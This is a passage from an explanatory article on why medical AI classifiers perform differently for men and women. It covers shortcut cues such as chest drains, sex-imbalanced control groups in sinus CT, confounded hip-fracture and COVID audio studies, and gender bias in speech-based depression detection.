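Among patients with a collapsed lung, the classifier did best on clusters with many chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and worst on clusters with few. It also gave higher scores to images with drains whether or not the lung had collapsed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

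Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Share of X-rays with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These shares fit the reversal that had puzzled Weng and colleagues. In the NIH collection, a larger share of men than women with a collapsed lung have a drain, which helps the classifier find them. In CheXpert, men and women with a collapsed lung have drains equally often, but among patients without one, more men than women have a drain, which makes false alarms more likely in men. A classifier that only looked for drains would have an AUC in CheXpert of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

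Olesen and colleagues then built a CheXpert test set in which drains were equally common in men and women. The gap, which had been highly significant, was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is the best evidence for a particular cause in any of these studies, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the gap. But a non-significant gap can still be real. They also could not repeat the test on the NIH collection, which had no drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. Some of the drain labels came from people without medical training.

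The method suggested a similar shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for heart monitor cables. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The classifier seems to use cables as a sign of disease, but the researchers did not test whether equalising how often cables appear closes the gap between the sexes.

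### What an average for women can hide

A table of results by sex may also miss a large difference between patients with and without a drain. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without. If drains were as common as in the NIH collection, where 57% of the women with a collapsed lung had none, its sensitivity would be 77% in men and 75% in women. A developer could call that similar, although the classifier misses 40% of the patients of either sex who have not yet had a drain and most need the diagnosis.

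In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a subgroup discovery method on X-rays where they knew which groups it should find. They had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and faint vertical lines, each correlated with the disease. The method recovered the resulting groups and their accuracy without information about either mark. On real X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. No group had accuracy that low when the same patients were split by recorded details such as sex and age, and the discovered groups did not match divisions by sex, age or ethnicity.

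A larger study by the same team, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, examined a classifier for an enlarged heart on 22,281 CheXpert images. Its accuracy was 88% in men and 87% in women, and its AUC 0.86 and 0.85. The method divided the images into 15 groups. In one of them, women and patients with support devices such as tubes were over-represented, and the classifier tended to predict disease. Here is how it compares with all women:

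| | All women | Discovered group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 59% |
| Specificity | 93% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The false alarm rate in this group was 17%, compared with 7% among women in general. The average for men didn't show that the classifier caught only 10% of enlarged hearts in a group with many heavy men.

Some of the contrast comes from the method, which uses the classifier's own scores to form the groups. Any group selected partly for high scores will contain more false alarms and fewer missed cases. AUC is less affected by this, and in the group with many women it did not differ significantly from the AUC for everyone else. The researchers caution that the traits they found in each group are associations, not proven causes. The result shows that error rates can vary widely within each sex even when the averages for men and women are similar,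 but not that support devices caused the false alarms.

### Blood tests and heart measurements

Outside imaging, the difference seems more likely to come from the patients, because the same measurement can mean different things in men and women. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four published types of model that detect liver disease from blood tests, using data from 441 men and 142 women in India. All four missed a larger share of cases in women, by 3 to 24 percentage points, and raised more false alarms in men.

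The ranking of blood markers by strength of association with disease also differed between women and men. The liver enzymes ALT and AST ranked fourth and fifth among women but seventh and eighth among men, while albumin ranked higher in men. This would be an example of what Pfohl and colleagues call presentation shift, where the disease looks different in each sex.

Straw and Wu tried to correct the shortage of women in the data by adding synthetic female patients, whose values fall between those of real patients. The gap between men and women in missed disease narrowed from 21 to 13 points in one model, widened from 24 to 29 in another, barely changed in a third and reversed in the fourth. In the enlarged data, only 31% of the women had liver disease, compared with 54% of the men. This may explain the poor results, because it gave the models a new basis for scoring women lower. When Straw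 and Wu ran automatic feature selection on these data, sex became one of the top two features.

Straw, Rees and Nachev did similar work on two heart datasets in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*. One dataset follows 299 patients with heart failure, and the models predict who will die. The ranking of the most useful measurements again differed by sex. Ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was 8.2 points lower in men who died than in men who survived, but the gap was only 4.4 points in women. A model that relied on it would therefore predict death better in men. However, only 34 women died, and the interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from about −3 to 10 points, so even this difference may be due to chance.

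In 13 of 16 experiments on the heart failure data, the models missed significantly more deaths among women. Adding synthetic records of women raised the share of missed deaths from 36% to 85% in women and from 28% to 67% in men. In the other dataset, on coronary artery disease, the same step seemed to work very well for women. It cut their share of missed disease from 25% to 5%, and the gap reversed to favour them.

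That success is doubtful. Judging by the sizes of the training sets, the researchers probably created the synthetic women before setting aside the test patients. If so, the test would have included artificial women who closely resembled those in the training data and were easy to classify. In the coronary data, a method designed to equalise error rates reduced the gap in missed disease from 28 to 19 points but lowered accuracy by 3 points. In the heart failure data, it reduced the gap from 21 to 20 points.

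Straw and colleagues acknowledge that disease in one sex may be harder to predict from these measurements, in which case no remedy of this kind would close the gap. Because their data include so few women, and their tests probably included synthetic patients, their results cannot show whether this or a shortage of real women explains the gap.

### Which cause fits which setting

| Setting | Best-supported cause | Main reason for doubt |
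|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one sex scarce in training | Training data | The effect varies by condition |
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays, both sexes well represented | Chest drains that are more common in one sex | The balancing test covered one collection |
| Alzheimer's on brain scans | Differences between male and female patients | Both studies that favour women used ADNI, and another model on ADNI did not favour them |
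| Parkinson's in the voice | Undecided | Results change with age mix and sample size |
| Liver and heart disease from clinical measurements | Undecided, with signs that markers differ by sex | Few women and flawed balancing |

A developer can narrow down the cause of a gap with modest effort. Retraining with a different sex mix will show whether the gap depends on the training data. If the gap barely changes, recruiting more patients of the disadvantaged sex is unlikely to close it. The next step is to test the classifier at another hospital, since a gap that reverses there cannot come mainly from anatomy. If the gap persists through both checks, the patients become the likelier explanation. Confirming that requires a measured difference in the disease, such as its severity or form, that accounts for the errors, and none of these studies has yet found one.

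## Whether equal results show that the features are not sex-specific

When a classifier performs equally well for men and women, some developers draw a conclusion about how it works. *A Deep Learning Framework Integrating the Spectral and Spatial Features* describes a classifier that sorts medical images into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Its results followed a similar trend in five age groups, and its developers took this to suggest that age does not influence the classification. They then ran the same check for gender.

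### Three invented models

A few invented models show why this inference is unsafe. In each case, the disease is equally common in men and women.

The two-sign model flags women who have sign A and men who have sign B. Each sign appears in 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy patients of the sex it is used for, so the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both sexes. Every measure in a subgroup table would be equal, even though the model uses entirely different features for men and women. If sign A appears in 10% of men whether or not they are sick, applying the women's rule to men would be no better than flagging one man in ten at random.

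The faint-sign model uses the same sign in everyone, but the sign is weaker in men. Suppose its strength averages 0 in healthy people, 2 in sick women and 1 in sick men, and follows a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.28, the model correctly classifies 90% of healthy people of either sex, but detects 76% of sick women and only 39% of sick men. Troponin in the Edinburgh study is a real example, although its peaks were lower in women.

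The bonus model also uses one sign, equally strong in both sexes. Scores average 40 in healthy people and 60 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 50. The model then adds 10 points if the patient is a woman.

| Model | Sensitivity, women and men | Specificity, women and men | AUC, women and men | Signs of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sign | 80%, 80% | 90%, 90% | 0.85, 0.85 | Different in each sex |
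| Faint-sign | 76%, 39% | 90%, 90% | 0.92, 0.76 | Shared |
| Bonus | 98%, 84% | 50%, 84% | 0.92, 0.92 | Shared, plus the patient's sex |

The two-sign model passes the usual check and the faint-sign model fails it, although only the two-sign model has sex-specific features.

A fixed shift in women's scores leaves the AUC within each sex unchanged, as in the earlier example where women scored 5 points lower. A developer who compares only AUCs would therefore report equal performance for a tool that wrongly flags half of all healthy women. Comparing sensitivity and specificity at the threshold would reveal this problem, but it doesn't always reveal that a model uses sex. If women's scores would otherwise be 10 points lower than men's, the 10-point bonus makes sensitivity, specificity and AUC all equal. The results are equal because the model uses sex, which may be good for patients but contradicts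 a claim that the model ignores sex.

The tests described earlier can distinguish these cases. Training on one sex and testing on the other would reveal the two-sign model, and editing an image's apparent sex could reveal the bonus.

### A real version of the bonus

In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing and speech that they collected through a phone app. With balanced data, the network had an AUC of 0.71, and its sensitivity and specificity were similar for men and women.

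Han and colleagues then picked 500 infected and 500 uninfected participants so that women made up 44% of the infected group and 85% of the uninfected group. Guessing "infected" for every man and "uninfected" for every woman would have been right for 705 of the 1,000. The network retrained on this biased data correctly identified only 23% of infected women but 93% of uninfected women. The researchers conclude that it tended to classify women as negative, and warn that such bias can raise the overall AUC.

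Comparing AUCs by sex might have missed this. If the scores of infected and uninfected women follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 23% and a specificity of 93% correspond to an AUC of about 0.70. On that assumption, the biased network ranked women about as well as the balanced network ranked everyone, even though it missed about three in four infected women.

### What separate results rule out

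A model that relies only on sex has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within each sex. If the confidence intervals for a classifier's AUC are entirely above 0.5 in both men and women, sex cannot be its only cue.

Statisticians use the same idea to remove the influence of a patient characteristic from a test's accuracy. In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, Janes and Pepe define an adjusted ROC curve that averages the curves for each group, and apply it to a blood test for prostate cancer in men of different ages. A developer can compare the adjusted AUC with the pooled AUC. If the pooled AUC is 0.85 and the AUC within each sex is only 0.60, much of the pooled performance came from sex or something closely tied to it.

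A model that performs well in both sexes may still use sex along with other cues, as the bonus model does. It may also use a cue that varies among women and among men but is unrelated to the disease. If heavier people were more likely to be in the healthy group, for example, a network that measured body size could do better than chance within each sex without detecting any illness.

### Sinus scans with mostly female controls

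A study of sinus scans from October 2026 shows how much this kind of evidence can settle. Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, trained a small network on CT scans of 776 adults from University Hospital Essen in Germany. Chronic rhinosinusitis is a long-lasting inflammation of the nose and sinuses, and some patients also develop nasal polyps, which are soft growths. The network had to sort each scan into one of three groups:

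| Group | Patients | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Controls without sinus disease | 399 | 84.7% |
| Sinusitis without polyps | 222 | 38.7% |
| Sinusitis with polyps | 155 | 35.5% |

The controls had endocrine orbitopathy, an eye disease usually linked to the thyroid. A radiologist had confirmed that their sinuses were clear, which made them suitable in that respect, but most of them were women. The researchers kept the same mix of diagnosis and sex in the training and test sets, so the network could have learned to use sex to predict the diagnosis and still have seemed accurate when tested.

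The test set had 79 controls (67 women and 12 men) and 76 patients with sinusitis (28 women and 48 men). Calling every woman a control and every man a patient, without looking at the scans, would have been right for 67 + 48 = 115 of the 155 people, or 74%. The published results imply that the network classified 136 people correctly, or 88%, only 21 more than this guess.

To remove the link between sex and diagnosis, Dalena and colleagues built sex-matched test sets, in which patients and controls have the same mix of men and women. They drew 1,000 random samples, each with 28 women and 12 men in each group. In such a sample, guessing that every man is sick and every woman is healthy is right for the 28 female controls and 12 male patients and wrong for the other 40 people.

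| Method | Accuracy in the full test set | Accuracy in sex-matched samples |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from sex | 74% | 50% |
| Network | 88% | 86% |

The network's average AUC was 0.929 in the matched samples, compared with 0.959 for distinguishing controls from everyone else in the full test set. Its performance therefore fell only slightly when sex could no longer help it classify people, which is good evidence that it did not depend mainly on sex.

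The reported range of 82.5–88.8% understates the uncertainty, even though it comes from 1,000 samples. The test set has only 28 women with sinusitis and 12 male controls, so the same 40 people appear in every sample and only the other 40 places change. The range reflects only the effect of redrawing those places. An interval that also allowed for which patients happened to be in the test set would be roughly 80–92%, still far above 50%.

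### The sinus results in each sex

A matched sample gives one figure for men and women together, so it can hide a difference between them. Dalena and colleagues also reported the three-way results separately:

| Measure | 95 women | 60 men |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy (average over the three groups) | 63% | 67% |
| AUC, average of each group against the other two | 0.901 (0.847–0.946) | 0.811 (0.725–0.891) |
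| AUC, sinusitis with polyps against sinusitis without | 0.770 (0.556–0.941) | 0.677 (0.502–0.841) |
| Patients with polyps correctly identified | 3 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

A sex-only model would have an AUC of 0.5 in each column, and the intervals for the average AUC are well above that. But the table does not show equal performance. Accuracy is higher in women partly because 71% of the women in the test set are controls, the group the network recognises best. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the proportion of controls, and it is slightly higher in men.

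The network recognised 27% of the women with polyps (interval 10–57%) and 55% of the men (34–74%). The counts are so small that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four if the true rates were equal. The figures are compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

Judging from the published accuracies, the network also wrongly diagnosed sinusitis in 6 of the 67 control women and 3 of the 12 control men. The higher rate in men could mean that the network treated being male as a sign of sinusitis, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). The matched samples show that any such effect did not account for most of the network's accuracy, but they cannot rule out a smaller one.

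Sex is almost no help in telling the two kinds of sinusitis apart, because the share of women is similar in both. On that task, the AUC for both sexes together was only 0.704, and the network classified 15 of the 31 patients with polyps as having sinusitis without polyps. The AUC for controls was 0.959, which might mean that the network recognised them partly by something other than healthy sinuses. The gap might also arise because the two kinds of sinusitis are hard to distinguish, since polyps and other swelling look alike on CT even to experienced readers.

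### What the sinus study could not exclude

Dalena and colleagues list the differences between controls and patients that remain after matching by sex. The most obvious is the controls' eye disease, which can change the tissue around the eyes. A network that detected those changes could identify controls of either sex without using the sinuses, and it would do well in both columns of the table and in every matched sample. The researchers recommend repeating the test with the eye sockets masked.

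The scans also came from many radiology providers across Germany, and the hospital's records did not consistently include the provider, the scanner model, the settings used to build the image or the area it covered. Controls and patients may have differed in any of these. The researchers also could not tell whether the network responded to polyps, inflammation in general or the effects of earlier surgery.

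Dalena and colleagues used HiResCAM, a method that marks which parts of a scan raised the score for the predicted group. In the test scans, the strongest mark was outside the patient's body, in the air or background, for 35 of 76 patients with sinusitis but only 3 of 79 controls. The researchers say this pattern is compatible with a shortcut based on the area covered by the scan, among other explanations. Such maps do not prove what a network relies on, but if this one did use the edges of the image, its features would be equally useful in men and women and would still be the wrong ones to rely on.

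### Cues that survive matching by sex

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured what happens when researchers match a test set on more and more characteristics. They trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested it on several sets, each with 207 images of fractures and a similar number without. The sets differed only in how the researchers chose the images without fractures:

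| Images with and without fractures matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these plus hospital details such as scanner and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

A developer who had matched patients only on age and sex would have concluded that the network was detecting fractures. With full matching it did no better than chance, so its predictions seem to have come mainly from the circumstances in which the hospital took each X-ray. Other networks trained on the same images could identify the scanner model perfectly. But matching does not always lower performance. When Badgeley and colleagues retested another team's fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99 after they matched on all the available details, though they had fewer details for those patients.

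The same thing happened with a much larger set of voice and cough recordings. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, used recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19. Most had taken a test because they felt ill, so symptoms and infection were much more strongly correlated in the study than in the general population. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on ordinary test data. When they matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and symptoms together, the AUC fell to 0.619.

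The AUC was about equally low across the matched groups, so the classifier performed evenly across people but was still mostly useless. Coppock and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining 0.119 of AUC above chance came from things they had not measured, such as background noise, and their exploratory checks were consistent with this.

Splitting results by gender is a weaker safeguard than this kind of matching because it controls only for gender. *SympCoughNet* (2025), a model that uses symptoms to help detect COVID-19 from coughs, lists gender among its "controlled confounders" and reports an AUC of 0.942 in men and 0.952 in women. Among people who reported a new continuous cough, its AUC was 0.786. The near-equal results for men and women did not show how much performance depended on differences in symptoms.

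Matching also requires a record of each characteristic being matched, and Achara and colleagues point out that many public collections of brain scans omit sex and race or have an uneven mix.

### Depression in recorded interviews

Sex was a strong clue to the diagnosis in the sinus data, but it is a weaker one in DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews that many researchers use to develop programs that detect depression from speech. The 189 participants talked to an on-screen character called Ellie, whom a researcher controlled from another room. They also filled in an eight-question questionnaire, with each answer scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counts as depression.

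Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, pointed out that depression was more common among the women in the training interviews:

| Training interviews | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 17 | 14 |
| Not depressed | 27 | 49 |
| Share depressed | 39% | 22% |

A network trained on these interviews could learn to treat a woman's voice as a sign of depression. To test this, Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt a published network that works from mel-spectrograms, which show how a recording's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. They trained it in the usual way, then on equal numbers of depressed women, depressed men, non-depressed women and non-depressed men. With the balanced data, its F1, averaged over depressed and non-depressed people, fell from 0.627 to 0.539, and from 0.634 to 0.549 in a second version with a different training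 setting. They concluded that the imbalance can lead researchers to overstate performance.

Balancing by gender removed too little training data to be a convincing explanation, on its own, for any drop in performance. The smallest group, depressed men, had 14 members, so the researchers cut the other three groups to 14 as well, leaving 56 of the 107 interviews. But the original method already discarded most of the non-depressed interviews so that the two diagnoses were equally common. It trained on about 31 depressed and 31 non-depressed people, so balancing by gender reduced the total from 62 to 56, and the depressed group from 31 to 28.

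A better objection concerns the 35 test interviews, in which 7 of 19 women (37%) and 5 of 16 men (31%) were depressed. Guessing from gender alone would give an AUC of only 0.53 on them, so a gender shortcut could hardly have raised the overall score. The fall in F1 is also about what three more misclassified interviews would cause.

The results for each gender are more informative. Bailey and Plumbley compared six pairs of networks, including some that worked from the raw sound. After balancing, F1 for depressed women fell in all six pairs, and F1 for depressed men rose in five. In one raw-sound network, it fell from 0.547 to 0.418 for women and rose from 0.471 to 0.555 for men. We would expect this if the original networks had given women something like the bonus and balancing had removed it. But these figures rest on seven depressed women and five depressed men, and the six pairs share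 the same test interviews, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

Overall, the raw-sound networks changed less than the others, with changes ranging from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 3%. Bailey and Plumbley had expected this because mel-spectrograms may emphasise pitch, which differs between men and women.

### Voice features that signal both gender and depression

Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, measured 88 voice features in the same 107 training interviews. They ranked the features twice, by how well they separated depressed from non-depressed people and by how well they separated women from men. The top five for depression, four of them measures of pitch, were all in the top 20 for gender. This overlap makes it easy for a model to learn gender as a shortcut. The features may still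 be useful for detecting depression, because depression can also change a person's pitch.

Their classifier also shows that equal results can mean little. With all 88 features, its balanced accuracy was 52.8% in women and 49.9% in men, not a significant difference. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, and the classifier labelled only one woman and one man as depressed. The researchers say it showed no bias and was of no practical use.

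Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech*, tested whether features designed to recognise individual speakers detect depression only because they reveal the speaker's sex and age. On a separate collection of 514 recordings, models given only sex and age had an F1 of 0.16 for depression, compared with 0.34 for models given the voice features. They also trained separate models for women and men on DAIC-WOZ, and these performed about equally well.

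Dumpala and colleagues conclude that the voice features do not rely completely on gender. The evidence supports this, because a model trained only on women cannot use gender to tell depressed women from other women. But a developer would also get similar results from two separate models if depression sounded different in men and women and each model had learned the signs for one sex, as in the two-sign model.

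### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, tried to remove the bonus from a trained model without discarding any interviews. Their method works as follows:

1. A small network predicts depression from gender alone.
2. A larger network predicts it from the voice and gender together.
3. During training, the researchers combine the two predictions, so that the small network absorbs the general tendency for women in the data to be depressed more often.
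4. For a new person, they compute the combined score. They then compute it again with a learned constant in place of the larger network's output, which estimates the score that gender alone would produce.
5. They subtract the second score from the first and use the remainder.

They tested the method on the 47 interviews of the DAIC-WOZ test set, in which 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men were depressed. Because these rates are similar, the set is nearly gender-matched, and guessing from gender alone would be right for 23 of the 47.

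They applied the method to two models. Before the correction, the better one had an F1 of 0.772 in women and 0.775 in men, so a subgroup table would have shown near-perfect equality. The other published figures make it possible to work out the counts behind those values:

| Better model | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
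| Not depressed, flagged | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The uncorrected model flagged 10 of the 24 women and 5 of the 23 men, although depression was equally common in both groups. It caught more of the depressed women but also raised more false alarms among women, as the bonus model does. These two differences almost exactly offset each other in the F1 score.

After the correction, the model flagged 7 women and 9 men, and it classified 39 of the 47 people correctly instead of 38. Hu and colleagues say that their method "significantly reduces" gender bias and improves detection. The model's tendency to flag women more often did change to a smaller tendency to flag men more often, but one more correct answer in 47 is no evidence of better detection.

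In the weaker model, the men's F1 rose from 0.582 to 0.654, which the researchers take as a sign that the model no longer depends on gender shortcuts. The change could be described more simply as a shift in which depressed people the model caught. It caught four of the seven depressed men, up from two, and three of the seven depressed women, down from five, so the total stayed at seven of 14.

When Hu and colleagues applied Bailey and Plumbley's balancing to the same two models, accuracy fell by the equivalent of one person out of 47 for one model and two for the other. The drops are in the same direction as the original finding, but differences this small are little more than noise.

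A larger test would still leave part of the claim open, because the method subtracts only the part of the score that depends directly on gender. The larger network still receives gender as an input alongside the voice, and Hu and colleagues keep that path on purpose so that the model can take the speaker's gender into account when interpreting the voice. The corrected model could therefore use different vocal signs for women and men. To find out, someone would have to train the voice model on one gender and test it on the other.
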